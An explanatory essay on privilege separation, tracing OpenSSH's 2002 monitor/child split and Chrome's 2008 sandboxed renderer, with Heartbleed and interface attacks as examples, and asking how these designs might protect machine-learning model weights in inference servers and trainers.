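# Privilege separation in OpenSSH and Chrome as models for splitting machine learning stacks

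## Background: secrets, untrusted input and the boundary between processes

Privilege separation divides a program into processes with different rights, so that a bug in one does not give an attacker the rights of another. The trusted process holds a secret or a special right. The untrusted process handles outside input and gets what it needs by sending requests to the trusted process. Designers assume that an attacker will eventually take over the untrusted process. The interface is the full set of requests it can send and the answers it can receive. OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote login, adopted privilege separation in 2002 by moving its network handling out of the process that has full rights over the machine. Google's Chrome browser has kept page rendering in a restricted process since 2008, and its developers divided the browser further in 2018. AI developers now keep a different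 kind of secret, the numbers that make up a trained model, in programs that also read input from strangers.

### Processes and their rights

A process is a running program together with the memory it works in. According to *Security Principles* (Popa and Wagner, 2020), a set of university lecture slides, the operating system guarantees that a process cannot read or write the memory of any other process and can change files only where it has permission. A process's protection domain is everything it may reach under these rules.

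Hardware enforces the memory rule. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the simplest version. The processor stores the lowest address the running program may use and the number of locations it may use from there, and circuitry checks every memory reference against both numbers. Only a supervisor program may change them, and other programs can enter the supervisor only at a planned point. Modern processors use tables of memory pages instead of the two numbers, and the supervisor has grown into the kernel, the core of the operating system, but the principle is the same.

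On Unix systems, every process carries its owner's user ID, which the kernel checks when the process opens a file or tries to interfere with another process. User ID 0 belongs to root, the administrator's account, and according to the Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*, a process that runs as root bypasses all of the kernel's permission checks. Linux can also grant root's power in smaller units, though *capabilities(7)* notes that one of these has grown so broad that it could be called "the new root".

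Splitting a program into two processes protects very little unless they run with different rights. On Linux, the barrier between processes under the same user ID is weak because a user can examine the memory of any of their own processes. The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* describes this as a particularly troubling weakness, because an attacker who takes over someone's chat client can then extract credentials from the same person's browser. The optional Yama module restricts this access.

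The halves still have to exchange data, which they do through inter-process communication. This includes channels such as pipes and sockets, which carry bytes from one process to another, and shared memory, which both can read and write. *Privman* (Kilpatrick, 2003), which describes a library for dividing Unix programs, points out that Unix checks permission for a file only when the file is opened. After that, the open file works as an access token, and one process can pass it to another over a socket. A trusted process can thus open a single file for an untrusted one without giving it the right to open any others.

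### How one parsing bug gives up a key

Much system software is written in C or C++, which leave it to the programmer to keep each read and write inside the intended piece of memory. If the programmer makes a mistake, the program may overwrite memory it should have left alone, for instance when an input is longer than the space set aside for it. This is a memory-corruption bug. An attacker who chooses the overflowing bytes carefully can often make the processor run instructions of the attacker's choosing. This is called arbitrary code execution, and it gives the attacker every right the process has.

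An attacker who can only read a process's memory can still steal its secrets. Heartbleed, a bug made public in April 2014, gave attackers this kind of access through OpenSSL, a library that many web servers use for encrypted connections. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) explains that either end of a connection could send a short "heartbeat" message to check whether the other end was still there. The message included a payload and a two-byte field giving the payload's length, and the receiver was supposed to send the payload back. OpenSSL never compared the declared length with the amount of data that had actually arrived. An attacker could send a few bytes, declare a length of 65,535, and receive those bytes followed by up to 64 KB of adjacent data from the server's memory. Adding the missing comparison fixed the bug. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that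 24–55% of the encrypted sites among the web's million most popular were initially vulnerable.

A web server also holds a private key, a number it uses to prove its identity, and in an undivided server the key is in the same memory as strangers' messages. Cloudflare, a company that runs web servers for other firms, at first doubted that anyone could use Heartbleed to extract a key. It set up a vulnerable server and invited the public to try, and someone succeeded in about nine hours. Sullivan reports in *The Results of the CloudFlare Challenge* that the first winner sent at least 2.5 million requests and the second around a hundred thousand. Two more people succeeded the next day, and all four used only Heartbleed. Cloudflare had rebooted the server during the contest, which may have made the key easier to find, so the request counts are a poor guide to how many an attack usually takes.

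If the key is instead held in a second process with a different user ID, the same bug returns memory from the first process, which never contained the key. The first process still needs signatures made with the key, so the protection depends on what it can request from the second. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, the paper on OpenSSH's privilege separation, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) advise that the interface should have no request that exports a private key, only one that returns a signature. An attacker who fully controls the first process can then obtain signatures for as long as the break-in lasts, and can read the traffic that passes through, but cannot copy the key.

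An attacker can keep using a stolen secret after the bug that exposed it is fixed. Of the sites still vulnerable two days after Heartbleed became public, Durumeric and colleagues found that only 10% replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14% of those kept the old private key, which defeated the purpose of the replacement. An operator can revoke a stolen key and issue another, but cannot revoke a copied model.

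### Least privilege and the trusted computing base

Moving the key applies least privilege, the rule that every program and user should have only the rights that the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this rule limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs to audit when a question of misuse comes up.

The trusted computing base, which still has to be audited, is everything that must work correctly for a given security goal to hold. *Design Patterns for Building Secure Systems*, a set of lecture notes by Wagner, calls a component trusted if it could defeat the goal by misbehaving, whether or not it deserves the trust. If the goal is that only authorised users can log in over SSH, the base includes the SSH server, the operating system (which could tamper with the server's memory) and the processor, but a web browser on the same machine should fall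 outside it. Wagner uses an industry figure of 1–5 defects per thousand lines of code, so a base of 1,000 lines might contain 1–5 defects and one of 100,000 lines might contain 100–500. Many defects don't affect security, but moving code out of the base should reduce the number that do.

*SoK* (Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2024), a review of 211 research efforts and 61 mainstream systems, distinguishes designs that confine one suspect component from designs that protect one sensitive component from the rest of the program. The usual tool for confinement is a sandbox, a set of operating-system restrictions that leave a process able to do almost nothing except use the interface. The review calls the opposite arrangement a "safebox". Protecting a model is mainly a safebox problem. Researchers have long urged developers to isolate cryptographic secrets, the obvious candidates for a safebox,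 but the review found no viable adoption by the leading cryptography libraries.

### Weights, inference servers and trainers

The secret in the machine learning case is the model's weights. A 2024 report on securing weights by RAND, an American research institute, uses the term for all the parameters that a model learns in training. They are a very long series of numbers, often millions or billions and sometimes trillions, according to an article in SecurityWeek. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own hardware, without the developer's permission or safeguards.

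An inference server is software that loads a model's weights and uses them to answer users' requests. When a request arrives over the network, the server checks the account, decodes the text and any attached image, and cuts the text into tokens, short fragments that each have a number. It groups several users' requests into a batch and runs the model, usually on accelerators (graphics processors or similar chips). Running the model combines the weights with the numbers from the requests in a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a score for every possible next token. The server picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Then it turns the tokens back into text, writes its logs and bills the customer.

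Running the model is the only one of these steps that reads the weights. An image decoder needs an image, and a tokenizer needs a vocabulary list.

A trainer is software that repeatedly updates weights from data, usually across many accelerators. It reads a batch of examples, runs the model on them, measures the error, calculates a small change to each weight that would reduce the error, and applies the changes. It periodically saves a copy of the weights so that a hardware fault does not destroy weeks of work. Here too, much of the code could work without access to the weights, including the code that reads and cleans data, schedules jobs and draws progress charts.

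The simplest way to build either program, and probably the most common, is to put all of this into one process, or into several under one user account. As with Heartbleed, a flaw in the image decoder then gives an attacker access to the same memory as the secret, or leaves them one permitted step away from it. Inference servers or trainers run in all five settings where RAND thinks weights need protection, which Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence* lists as training, research, internal use, public access over the network, and installation on a customer's premises.

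### Where an attack can land

An attacker who wants the secret in a divided program can look for a bug in the untrusted part, the interface, the trusted part, or the software and hardware that both parts run on, such as the kernel. Dividing the program helps a great deal against bugs in the untrusted part, but hardly at all against bugs in the layers both parts share.

The division is meant to protect the secret when the untrusted part has a bug. Provos and colleagues assumed that the attacker gains complete control of the untrusted process and can make any system call (a request to the kernel) from it. Even then, the secret stays in another process's memory. The attacker still gets the data of any users whom the compromised process was serving. Unless a sandbox or resource limit prevents it, the attacker may also be able to exhaust the machine's resources or open connections to neighbouring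 machines.

Splitting a program creates a new place to attack, because requests between processes replace ordinary function calls. A malformed request can trigger a bug in the code that decodes it, and a well-formed request can make the trusted part do something its designers should never have allowed. Kilpatrick considered the protocol between the two processes the largest area of vulnerability in Privman, and warned that a privileged process which grants every request provides only an illusion of security. Shared memory adds a timing problem, because the untrusted part can change a value after the trusted part has checked it but before it uses it. The trusted part can prevent this by copying the value first, then checking and using the copy.

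Such flaws are common. *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that corrupts the data crossing a possible boundary and monitors for failures. The tool found 629 potential vulnerabilities in 25 popular applications. One was in ImageMagick, an image-processing program, at the boundary with the library it uses to read PostScript files. An existing tool could already run that library in a separate process. But ImageMagick gave the library a function that copied a message to an address, and it didn't check the message, address or length that the library supplied. A hostile library could therefore write anywhere in ImageMagick's memory, which the separation was meant to protect. The researchers also extracted keys from an isolated copy of OpenSSL.

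Most of these boundaries ran through existing programs whose developers had never expected attacks from the other side, so the count of 629 is better evidence about retrofitted interfaces than about those designed for untrusted input. It is still relevant to machine learning, because anyone dividing an existing inference server would also be retrofitting. *Compartmentalization-Aware Automated Program Repair* (2026) attributes interface flaws to missing checks on what crosses the boundary, but Lefeuvre and colleagues found that fixing them often meant reworking the interface and redesigning part of the program. They also found that the number of functions in an interface did not correlate with the number of flaws, and that the complexity of the objects passing through it mattered more. Dividing a program therefore helps at the interface only to the extent that the requests are simple and the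 trusted part checks them.

Dividing a program does not contain a bug in the trusted part's own code, because an attacker who exploits it already has the secret. A bug is in this code, rather than in the interface, if the trusted part correctly accepted a request, or received none, but its own code still failed. Some bugs will be hard to classify this way. The division reduces the amount of code in which such a bug can occur, though libraries count towards the total. According to Provos and colleagues, nearly half of the lines that still ran with privilege after OpenSSH was divided came from OpenSSL.

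Both parts rely on the operating system, its drivers and the processor to enforce the boundary between them, so a bug in any of these can remove it. Provos and colleagues assumed that the system call interface was secure. A sandbox can reduce the risk by limiting which system calls the untrusted part can make, and therefore which kernel bugs it can reach. Some processor flaws leak data only within a single process, and a second process protects against those. Drivers are a particular concern for machine learning because any process that uses an accelerator directly has to communicate with its driver, part of which normally runs with kernel privileges.

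### From keys to weights

OpenSSH's private key takes up a few kilobytes at most, and a login needs it for only one or two signatures. A trillion model weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. That size helps the defender in one respect, because an attacker copying 64 KB at a time would need some 30 million Heartbleed replies to get them all. But the server uses the weights for every token of every answer, so the part that holds them cannot be a small program that runs only occasionally to sign something. It does most of the computing and relies on large libraries and a vendor's driver. In a trainer, researchers also keep rewriting the code that does this computing. Chrome is perhaps a closer model in one way, since its untrusted part needs constant service from the trusted one, but in 2008 it was designed chiefly to protect the user's computer, not one enormous secret. The question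 is which features of these two designs carry over to weights, and which worked only because the secret was small or the trusted code seldom changed.

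## 2002 to 2003: OpenSSH moves network handling out of the root process

The SSH daemon, OpenSSH's server, waits for connections on port 22, checks who is connecting, and gives that person a command line on the machine. Before 2002 it did all of this as root. Niels Provos and Markus Friedl then divided it into a monitor, which kept root privileges, and an unprivileged child, which read everything that arrived from the network. The 2003 paper by Provos and colleagues, which calls the child the "slave", explains the design and measures its effect on performance.

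The privilege separation code reached portable OpenSSH, the version for systems other than OpenBSD, on 21 and 22 March 2002, according to *Upcoming OpenSSH vulnerability* (Steves, 2002). OpenSSH made it the default on 21 June with *release 3.3* (2002) and later made it mandatory.

Other servers had been divided this way before OpenSSH. Lefeuvre and colleagues trace the division of applications into small compartments to the mail servers qmail and Postfix, along with OpenSSH. Solar Designer (2002), in *Re: Upcoming OpenSSH vulnerability*, wrote that SSH had been the only internet service in the Openwall Linux distribution without some division of this kind. But mail delivery needs little contact between the separated parts, whereas a login server must accept a connection from an unidentified client and then give that client one particular user's rights while the encrypted connection is still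 open.

### Why the daemon stayed root for a whole session

The old daemon forked a copy of itself to serve each client. The copy kept root's rights until the client disconnected because it might need them at any moment. The client and server can replace their encryption keys during a session, and the server then has to prove its identity again with its private host key. A user may also want a pseudo-terminal, which is software that stands in for the screen and keyboard a command line runs on. To create one, the daemon had to open a device that belonged to root and transfer it to the user. It also needed root's rights to start the user's shell under the right user ID and to clean up the terminal afterwards.

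These jobs took up little of the code, but the rest ran in the same process. A bug in packet decoding or decompression could therefore give an attacker root, sometimes before the attacker had supplied a password.

Provos and colleagues put the boundary inside the program, where the monitor can track the login. A sandbox around the whole daemon would not have helped much. It cannot detect whether the current client has logged in, so it must permit everything a logged-in user might need, and an attacker who takes over the daemon gets the same permissions.

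### One login, from connection to shell

When a client connects, the listening daemon forks as before, and the new process becomes the monitor. It creates a pair of connected sockets and forks again to produce the unprivileged child. The child gives up its privileges before it reads anything from the network. It makes an empty directory the root of its file system, so that it can no longer open files by name, and then switches to a user ID and group ID that nothing else uses. OpenSSH's installation notes suggest the directory `/var/empty` and a locked account called "sshd".

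Forking complicates this step because the child begins with a copy of its parent's memory, including the host keys. Bittau, Marchenko and colleagues, in *Wedge*, which describes a system for dividing programs more finely, criticise the approach as brittle because the programmer has to erase every secret by hand, and a library may have left copies the programmer doesn't know about. They cite a version of OpenSSH in which PAM, a set of interchangeable libraries that many Unix systems use to check logins, left such copies. For the host keys, the start-up code in OpenSSH's *upstream commit* (2015) replaces each private key with its public counterpart before the child changes its root directory.

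All the children waiting for a login also share one user ID, which would normally let a captured child interfere with the others. Provos and colleagues rely on the operating system to prevent this. The operating system marks any process that has switched away from root, and only root may then signal or trace it.

The child and the client now agree on encryption keys using the Diffie-Hellman method, which lets two parties derive a shared secret over an open line. The method needs a set of large numbers called a group, and the server keeps suitable groups in a file that the child can't open. So the child sends the monitor the smallest, preferred and largest sizes it will accept, and the monitor returns a group. The child then hashes the values that the two sides have sent and sends the hash to the monitor, which signs it with the host key. The client checks the signature to confirm that it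 has reached the right server. From then on, both ends encrypt everything they send.

The client sends a user name, which the child process forwards to the monitor. The monitor looks up the account, decides whether that user may log in, and returns the account record with the password entry replaced by an asterisk. It also stores the user name for the later password check. The child's request for that check has no user name field, so an attacker who controls the child cannot have one user approved and then log in as another.

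For password login, the child forwards the password to the monitor, which reports whether it is correct. Public-key login takes two requests. In the first, the child sends a key, and the monitor checks whether it is acceptable for the account and stores it if so. In the second, the child sends the user's signature. The monitor confirms that the key is the one it approved and that the signed data contains the stored user name and this session's identifier, and then verifies the signature. Only the monitor decides whether a login has succeeded, so an attacker who controls the child cannot log in by making it report success.

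Once the user has authenticated, the child sends the monitor the state needed to continue the connection and exits. The monitor then forks a new child, which switches to the user's ID and takes over the connection. The new child has only that user's rights, so it still depends on the monitor to allocate terminals and to sign when the client and server replace their keys. In an ordinary shell session, privilege separation adds one process per login.

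### Three kinds of request and a table of what is allowed

Each message from the child starts with a 32-bit length and an 8-bit request type. Provos and colleagues classify requests by what the child gets back.

Most of these requests are informational, meaning that the child receives data or a yes-or-no answer that it would need root privileges to obtain itself. The requests for the group, the signature and the password check are all informational.

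A capability request returns an open file over the socket. For terminals, the monitor opens the device, makes the user its owner and passes the open file to the child.

The third kind, a change of identity, happens once, at the moment of login.

In *monitor.c*, the monitor's source file, Provos and Friedl (2002) gave every request a table entry with its number, a set of flags and the function that handles it. One flag marks a request as currently permitted. When an SSH version 2 connection starts, only the requests for a group and a signature have this flag. The function that produces the signature then permits the user-name request. Answering that request permits another that names the type of login, and answering this one permits the password and public-key checks. Because the monitor itself tracks the order of the protocol, a compromised child process cannot skip ahead.

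Another flag disables a request after one use. In the June 2002 version, five of the eight standard requests before login have this flag, including those for the group, the signature and the user name. The password check can be repeated because people mistype passwords. If the child sends an unknown request or one that is not currently permitted, the monitor exits and the session ends. The monitor also repeats checks that an uncompromised child would already have made. For example, it checks that the three group sizes are in a sensible order because, according to a comment in the code, the child may have been corrupted.

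After login, the monitor switches to a second table with only five requests, which supply a group, supply a signature, create a terminal, clean up a terminal, and end the session. The group and signature requests can now be used more than once because the two ends may replace their keys repeatedly.

The table controls which requests the monitor answers and when, but an answer can still reveal too much. Bittau and colleagues found that the user-name request returns a record if the account exists and nothing if it doesn't. An attacker who controls the child can use this to search for valid names, though the once-only flag allows only one guess per connection. The researchers' own version returns a dummy record for unknown names.

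### The child gets a signature and never the key

To get a signature, the child sends the number of a host key and 20 bytes of data, the length of the hash. The monitor rejects data of any other length; otherwise it signs the data and returns the signature. Neither table contains a request that returns the key.

A compromised child can still use the key through the monitor, which cannot check what the 20 bytes represent. Marchenko and Karp, in *Structuring Protocol Implementations to Protect Sensitive Data*, call this an oracle attack. An attacker who has compromised a child and can intercept another user's connection can have the monitor sign the values from that connection, and so impersonate the server. The once-only flag limits this to one signature per connection before login, but the second table sets no limit after login.

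They describe a worse problem with public-key logins. The child chooses the first 20 bytes that the monitor signs. The monitor stores those bytes as the session's identifier and later checks the user's signature against it. An attacker who captured a child during a real user's login and kept the identifier and signature can supply both again through another captured child. The monitor will then accept the old signature as a new login by that user.

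The child also computes the encryption keys for the session. An attacker between a user and the server could take control of the child during key exchange, let the user log in normally, and read the whole session, including any password.

None of these attacks gives the attacker root access, the outcome Provos and colleagues had set out to prevent. Marchenko and Karp also wanted to protect users' data, and they treated the session keys as secrets. In their redesign, a second trusted process derives the session keys and computes the value to be signed, which always includes fresh random data from the server. The process that holds the host key accepts values only from this second process, so a signature is useless outside its own session. The redesign adds to the trusted code, but Marchenko and Karp argue that the added code had always handled sensitive data and that the original design had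 wrongly classed it as harmless.

### Moving a live session to a new process

Changing identity was the hardest part to build. A Unix process without root's rights has no portable way to become another user, and Solaris was the only system Provos and colleagues knew of that offered any way. So the first child has to exit and a new one take its place without interrupting the client's connection.

The new child needs the encryption and authentication algorithms with their secret keys, the packet counters for each direction, any network data still in buffers, and the compression state. The first child sends most of this to the monitor in a message. The paper notes that "exporting state is messy", and the compression state was the main problem.

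OpenSSH compresses traffic with the zlib library, which treats everything sent in one direction as a single stream. zlib keeps a dictionary of earlier data to refer back to, and the client maintains a matching one. The server can't restart compression partway through the stream, because the client would decode later packets against the wrong dictionary. It also can't easily pack the dictionary into a message, because zlib's data is full of pointers (addresses of other data in memory) and OpenSSH doesn't control its layout.

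zlib lets the calling program supply its own memory allocation functions. Provos and colleagues supplied functions that allocate from a region shared by the monitor and the child. The data survives when the child exits and stays at the same addresses, so the pointers remain valid. A second shared region holds the records of which pieces of the first are in use. Some of the records for the second region are in the child's private memory and disappear with it, so the monitor rebuilds them. In the June 2002 source, the two regions take up 1.25 MB and 64 KB per connection. On a system without suitable shared memory, the administrator has to turn compression off.

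This transfer also exposes the monitor to data from a process that an attacker may control. In the June 2002 source, the monitor itself receives the message, separates its fields and rebuilds the key structures. The function that does this is marked with a comment that it needs careful sanity checking. The code only partly matches the description by Provos and colleagues, who write that the new child unpacks the exported data, so corrupt data cannot affect the monitor. An attacker can reach this code only after logging in, which anyone with an account can do.

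"Preventing Privilege Escalation" also describes a design with three processes that would have avoided the transfer. The first child would keep encrypting and decrypting traffic after login. The monitor would start a second child with the user's rights to run the shell, and all communication would pass through the first child. This design needs no exported state or shared memory.

They rejected using three processes per login because three are harder to synchronize than two and the traffic would have to be copied between processes more often. They also saw little gain in security, since an attacker who exploited the encryption code after logging in could run commands as that user, which a logged-in user can already do. They acknowledged that three processes might help where the administrator restricts which commands a user may run.

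Marchenko and Karp later pointed out that OpenSSH replaced its child process after login because of this difficulty with user IDs, not as a defence. They argue for replacing it earlier, as soon as the key exchange ends, so that code captured during the unauthenticated part of the connection never gets the session key.

### What the division cost

Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines, or 2%, and added about 3,000 for the monitor and for packing data. Many of the changes affected a single line. For example, they wrapped the daemon's call to a password-checking function so that the child would send a request to the monitor instead. They first had to clean up the interfaces in some parts of the program, which they thought made the code easier to understand and audit.

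They measured speed on a 1.13 GHz Pentium III laptop:

| Operation | Undivided | Divided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Login, uncompressed | 0.767 s ± 0.011 | 0.774 s ± 0.010 |
| Login, compressed | 0.775 s ± 0.007 | 0.777 s ± 0.007 |
| 10 MB transfer, uncompressed | 1.989 s ± 0.022 | 1.994 s ± 0.014 |
| 10 MB transfer, compressed | 4.229 s ± 0.037 | 4.243 s ± 0.041 |

Every difference is smaller than the margins of error. "Preventing Privilege Escalation" describes this result as unsurprising, because the monitor and the child never exchange large amounts of data. A password login takes roughly half a dozen small requests, and during a file transfer the 10 MB passes through the child without reaching the monitor.

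Dividing a program can slow it much more when it crosses the boundary between its parts more often. Bittau and colleagues divided both OpenSSH and the Apache web server with the same tools. Logging in to their OpenSSH took 0.148 seconds, against 0.145 for the undivided program. Their Apache, which created two compartments and made eight or nine calls to trusted code for every web request, handled 170 encrypted requests per second, against 247 for the original. In a test where clients reused earlier session keys, which removed most of the cryptographic work and made the overhead more visible, it ran at 27% of the original's speed, though they considered that workload unrealistic. A divided inference server would have to call the part holding the weights for every token, so it looks more like their Apache than their OpenSSH.

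Compatibility was a bigger problem than speed, at least at first. The design required the operating system to pass open files between processes, which some systems could not do. Vinschen (2002), in *[ANNOUNCEMENT] Updated* told users of Cygwin, which runs Unix programs on Windows, that they had to switch privilege separation off. OpenSSH's later installation notes list Cygwin among four systems on which privilege separation works only before login. Users of older Linux kernels had to disable compression, and the many versions of PAM were written on the assumption that one process would handle the whole login.

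Friedl (2002), in *Revised OpenSSH Security Advisory*, described privilege separation as about 90% functional in version 3.3. Vendor statements in the CERT Coordination Center's *OpenSSH vulnerabilities in challenge response handling* (2002) show some reluctance to adopt it. Sun left it out of its update because it was not yet stable enough on Solaris, and SuSE considered going back to an older version of OpenSSH.

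### The bugs it would have contained

Provos and colleagues list five earlier or recent problems that could have given an attacker root in the undivided daemon:

| Bug | When an attacker could use it | What the attacker gets from the divided daemon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integer overflow in the code that detects attacks on SSH-1's CRC32 checksum | Before login | The unprivileged child |
| Memory error in zlib | Before login | The unprivileged child |
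| Off-by-one error in the channel code | After login | The user's own rights |
| Error in passing Kerberos tickets, a form of login credential | After login | The user's own rights |
| Error in challenge-response login | Before login | The unprivileged child |

The channel bug affected versions 2.0 to 3.0.2, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *OpenSSH contains a one-off overflow of an array* (2002). The zlib bug was in another project's library, so auditing OpenSSH's own source would not have found it.

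The challenge-response bug is the best evidence of the five because it was discovered after Provos and Friedl had written the monitor. In this type of login, the server sends one or more questions, and the client returns a count followed by that many answers. The daemon multiplied the count by the size of a pointer to calculate how much memory to allocate. A very large count made the result overflow to a small number, so the daemon allocated too little memory and wrote the answers past the end of it. The fix rejected any count above 100.

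On 24 June 2002, before a fix was public, Theo de Raadt, who led the OpenBSD project, urged everyone to install version 3.3 and turn on privilege separation (*Upcoming OpenSSH vulnerability*, de Raadt 2002). Version 3.3 still contained the bug, but he refused to give details. Friedl later explained that even advising people to disable challenge-response login would have narrowed attackers' search to about 500 of the daemon's 27,000 lines. Version 3.4 fixed the bug two days after de Raadt's message, and someone published a working attack within a day of the fix.

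De Raadt told users that the bug was "not exploitable" in a daemon running with privilege separation. The CERT Coordination Center was more careful, warning that an intruder could still exploit the bug but might be confined to the restricted child process, and that denial-of-service attacks would still work. Friedl had heard of no break-ins that resulted from the way the project announced the problem. That is weak evidence about privilege separation, since administrators also disabled OpenSSH, blocked port 22 or installed the fix.

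### Does two thirds of the code mean two thirds of the bugs?

Provos and colleagues found that after the division, 17,589 lines of code (67.7%) ran without privilege and 8,391 (32.3%) still ran with it, counting both OpenSSH's own code and the libraries it used. The monitor accounted for only 900 of the privileged lines. From this they estimated that two thirds of newly discovered or introduced bugs would not lead to privilege escalation. They called this a back-of-the-envelope analysis and said it assumed that bugs are spread fairly evenly over the code.

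All five bugs in the paper's list were on the unprivileged side. If each bug had an independent 67.7% chance of being there, all five would be there about 14% of the time. The list is therefore compatible with the estimate, and is slight evidence that the real share is higher. But the sample is small, and the list was assembled to illustrate what the design could do.

A better reason to expect more than two thirds is that attackers can directly reach bugs in the unprivileged child, which decodes packets, decompresses data and parses whatever a stranger sends. They can use a bug in the monitor only if a permitted request leads to it. But the monitor and its interface were new code in 2002, and researchers later found bugs there. The estimate also leaves out the kernel, although Provos and colleagues knew of a bug in OpenBSD's `select` call that let an attacker run code in the kernel.

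The percentage of code that runs as root also depends on which code is counted. De Raadt described a daemon of about 27,000 lines, of which about 2,500, or 9%, still ran as root. In the paper, the figure for OpenSSH's own code, without libraries, is 25%. The paper's figure with libraries is the most useful of the three for judging risk, because a bug in a library that runs as root is as dangerous as one in the monitor.

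The risk to a secret depends on how much code can read it. In the 2002 design, one root process holds the host key, checks passwords and creates terminals, so a bug in the code for any of these jobs can expose the key. Bittau and colleagues started again from the last version of OpenSSH before privilege separation and gave each privileged job its own compartment. In their version, about 3,300 lines ran with some privilege and 14,000 with none, but only 280 lines were in the compartment that could read the host key.

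## 2008: Chrome puts page rendering in a sandbox

In 2008, most browsers parsed untrusted pages and ran their scripts in the same process that held the user's saved passwords, a structure NCSA Mosaic had introduced in 1993. A bug anywhere in the browser could give the owner of a malicious page all of the user's privileges. Internet Explorer 7 had a partial defence on Windows Vista, where a protected mode stopped a compromised browser from writing to the user's files, but the attacker could still read them and send them elsewhere.

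*The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, a 2008 technical report by Barth, Jackson and Reis, describes Google's alternative and compares it to privilege separation in OpenSSH. Chromium is the open-source project from which Google builds Chrome. Its trusted browser process corresponds to OpenSSH's monitor, but runs with the user's rights instead of root's. The untrusted renderer is a sandboxed process that parses pages and runs their scripts. OpenSSH has to give the client a user's rights after login, but a web page never logs in to the computer that displays it, so a renderer stays restricted until it exits.

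### What the design was meant to stop

Barth and colleagues assume that the attacker owns a web address with a valid security certificate, can persuade the user to visit it, and knows an unpatched browser bug that allows arbitrary code execution. Only the bug is expensive. They put the price of the address, the certificate and a server at about $5, and researchers in an earlier study attracted a quarter of a million visitors for about $50.

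The sandbox should prevent this attacker from installing malware that remains after the user closes the browser, recording what the user types into other programs, or reading files on the user's disk.

Other attacks were out of scope. Someone who captured a renderer could alter an honest site's page to collect a password, or use the browser to fetch pages from servers behind a company's firewall. The largest omission concerned the same-origin policy, which bars a script from one web origin (a scheme, host and port) from reading another origin's data. The renderer enforced this policy, so an attacker who captured it could ignore the policy. According to Barth and colleagues, that attacker could obtain every site's cookies, including those that keep the user logged in, and every password saved in the browser.

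The browser process stored those cookies and passwords but would send them to a renderer on request. OpenSSH's monitor has no request that returns the host key. An operator who copied Chrome's 2008 design to protect a model would protect the server's files, but the sandboxed process could still obtain the weights by requesting them.

### Dividing the work

Barth and colleagues assign the browser's tasks as follows:

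| Process | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Renderer | Parsing HTML, CSS and XML; decoding images; running JavaScript; matching regular expressions; laying out and drawing pages |
| Browser process | Storing cookies, history and passwords; managing windows and the location bar; network connections and their encryption; the disk cache; downloads; the clipboard; the list of known malicious sites |
| Both | Parsing web addresses and Unicode text |

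Chrome's developers assigned most parsing and decoding to the renderer because these tasks had caused many past browser vulnerabilities. The renderer decodes even the small icon that a site supplies for the browser to show beside its name. The browser process fetches the icon from the network and sends it to a renderer, which decodes it and returns an uncompressed bitmap. The browser process then copies the bitmap to the screen. The bitmap is little more than a grid of colour values, so the browser process has hardly anything to parse. If the icon exploits a bug in the image decoder, the attacker gains control of a renderer, not the browser process.

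The technical report describes exceptions to the rule. The browser process parsed the headers of web servers' responses and decompressed compressed responses. Reis is less exact in Chromium Blog's *Multi-process Architecture* (2008), writing that the browser process makes no attempt to parse content from the web. Moving the header parsing and decompression to the renderer would have complicated the network code and slowed it down. Chrome's developers later gave the network code its own process. Darin Fisher, who wrote the first multi-process version of Chrome, explains in Chromium's *What's Up With Processes* (2023) that this code, like the JavaScript engine, handles data that attackers can control.

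Other tasks were assigned for historical reasons. For example, the browser process displayed the alert boxes that scripts can open, while the renderer displayed drop-down menus.

Chromium's sandboxed renderer had about 1,000,000 lines of code. Its trusted browser process had about 700,000, more than 80 times as much as still ran with privilege in OpenSSH after it was split. Nobody could audit that much code as closely as OpenSSH's monitor.

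### The Windows sandbox

Chrome first ran only on Windows, and its sandbox used security features that Windows already had. Every Windows process carries an access token, which Chromium Blog's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) compares to an ID card. The token lists the process's owner, the owner's groups, and any special privileges. Files, system settings and many other objects each have a list of who may use them. When a process tries to open one, Windows compares the process's token with the object's list.

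Chrome removes every privilege from the renderer's token and disables its groups. It then converts the token into a restricted token, for which Windows checks access twice, the second time using a separate list of groups, and grants access only if both checks succeed. Chrome puts only a null user on the second list. That user normally has no access to any object, so Windows denies the renderer access to almost everything.

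The screen, keyboard and mouse have no access lists, so the token doesn't protect them. Programs on the same Windows desktop can also send messages to each other's windows without a security check. Chrome therefore puts renderers on a separate, invisible desktop, where they cannot see the user's screen or record keystrokes meant for other programs. It also places each renderer in a job object, a Windows feature for limiting groups of processes, which stops the renderer from starting new processes or using the clipboard.

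Chromium's *Sandbox*, the project's current design document, still lists all three mechanisms, along with a fourth called integrity levels and many later additions. It explains that the browser process opens almost everything a renderer needs and passes it the open handles, much as OpenSSH's monitor passes an open terminal to its child. The sandbox should have almost no effect on speed, because an uncompromised renderer doesn't try to open things it isn't allowed to access.

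Existing code sometimes tried to access files directly, which the sandbox blocked. For example, the renderer used WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari, and tried to load font files from the system's font directory. *Browser Security*, a 2009 article by Reis, Barth and Pizano, describes the workaround. Windows keeps loaded fonts in a cache that all processes share, so the browser process loads the font and the renderer reads it from the cache.

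The sandbox also had gaps. The FAT32 file system, common on USB sticks, has no access control lists, so a compromised renderer could read and change anything on the stick. Some third-party programs created objects that any process on the machine could use. On Windows XP, the low-level calls for opening a network connection appeared to make no access check, though Barth and colleagues tried to open a connection from inside the sandbox and failed.

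A bug in Windows could defeat the sandbox. The Chromium design document states that Windows offers no practical way to stop sandboxed code from calling system services. Later versions of Chrome block one large group of these calls.

### What the renderer may ask for

The interface grew out of practical needs as well as security. In Fisher's account, the earliest prototype placed WebKit's window, which belonged to another process, inside the browser's own. The team soon replaced this with a channel that carried pictures one way and user input the other, and the browser process became a "glorified image viewer". Network access moved to the browser process partly because tabs have to share cookies, so that someone who logs in to Gmail in one tab is still logged in when opening it in another. Once the browser process was handling these requests, the team could remove the renderer's own network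 access.

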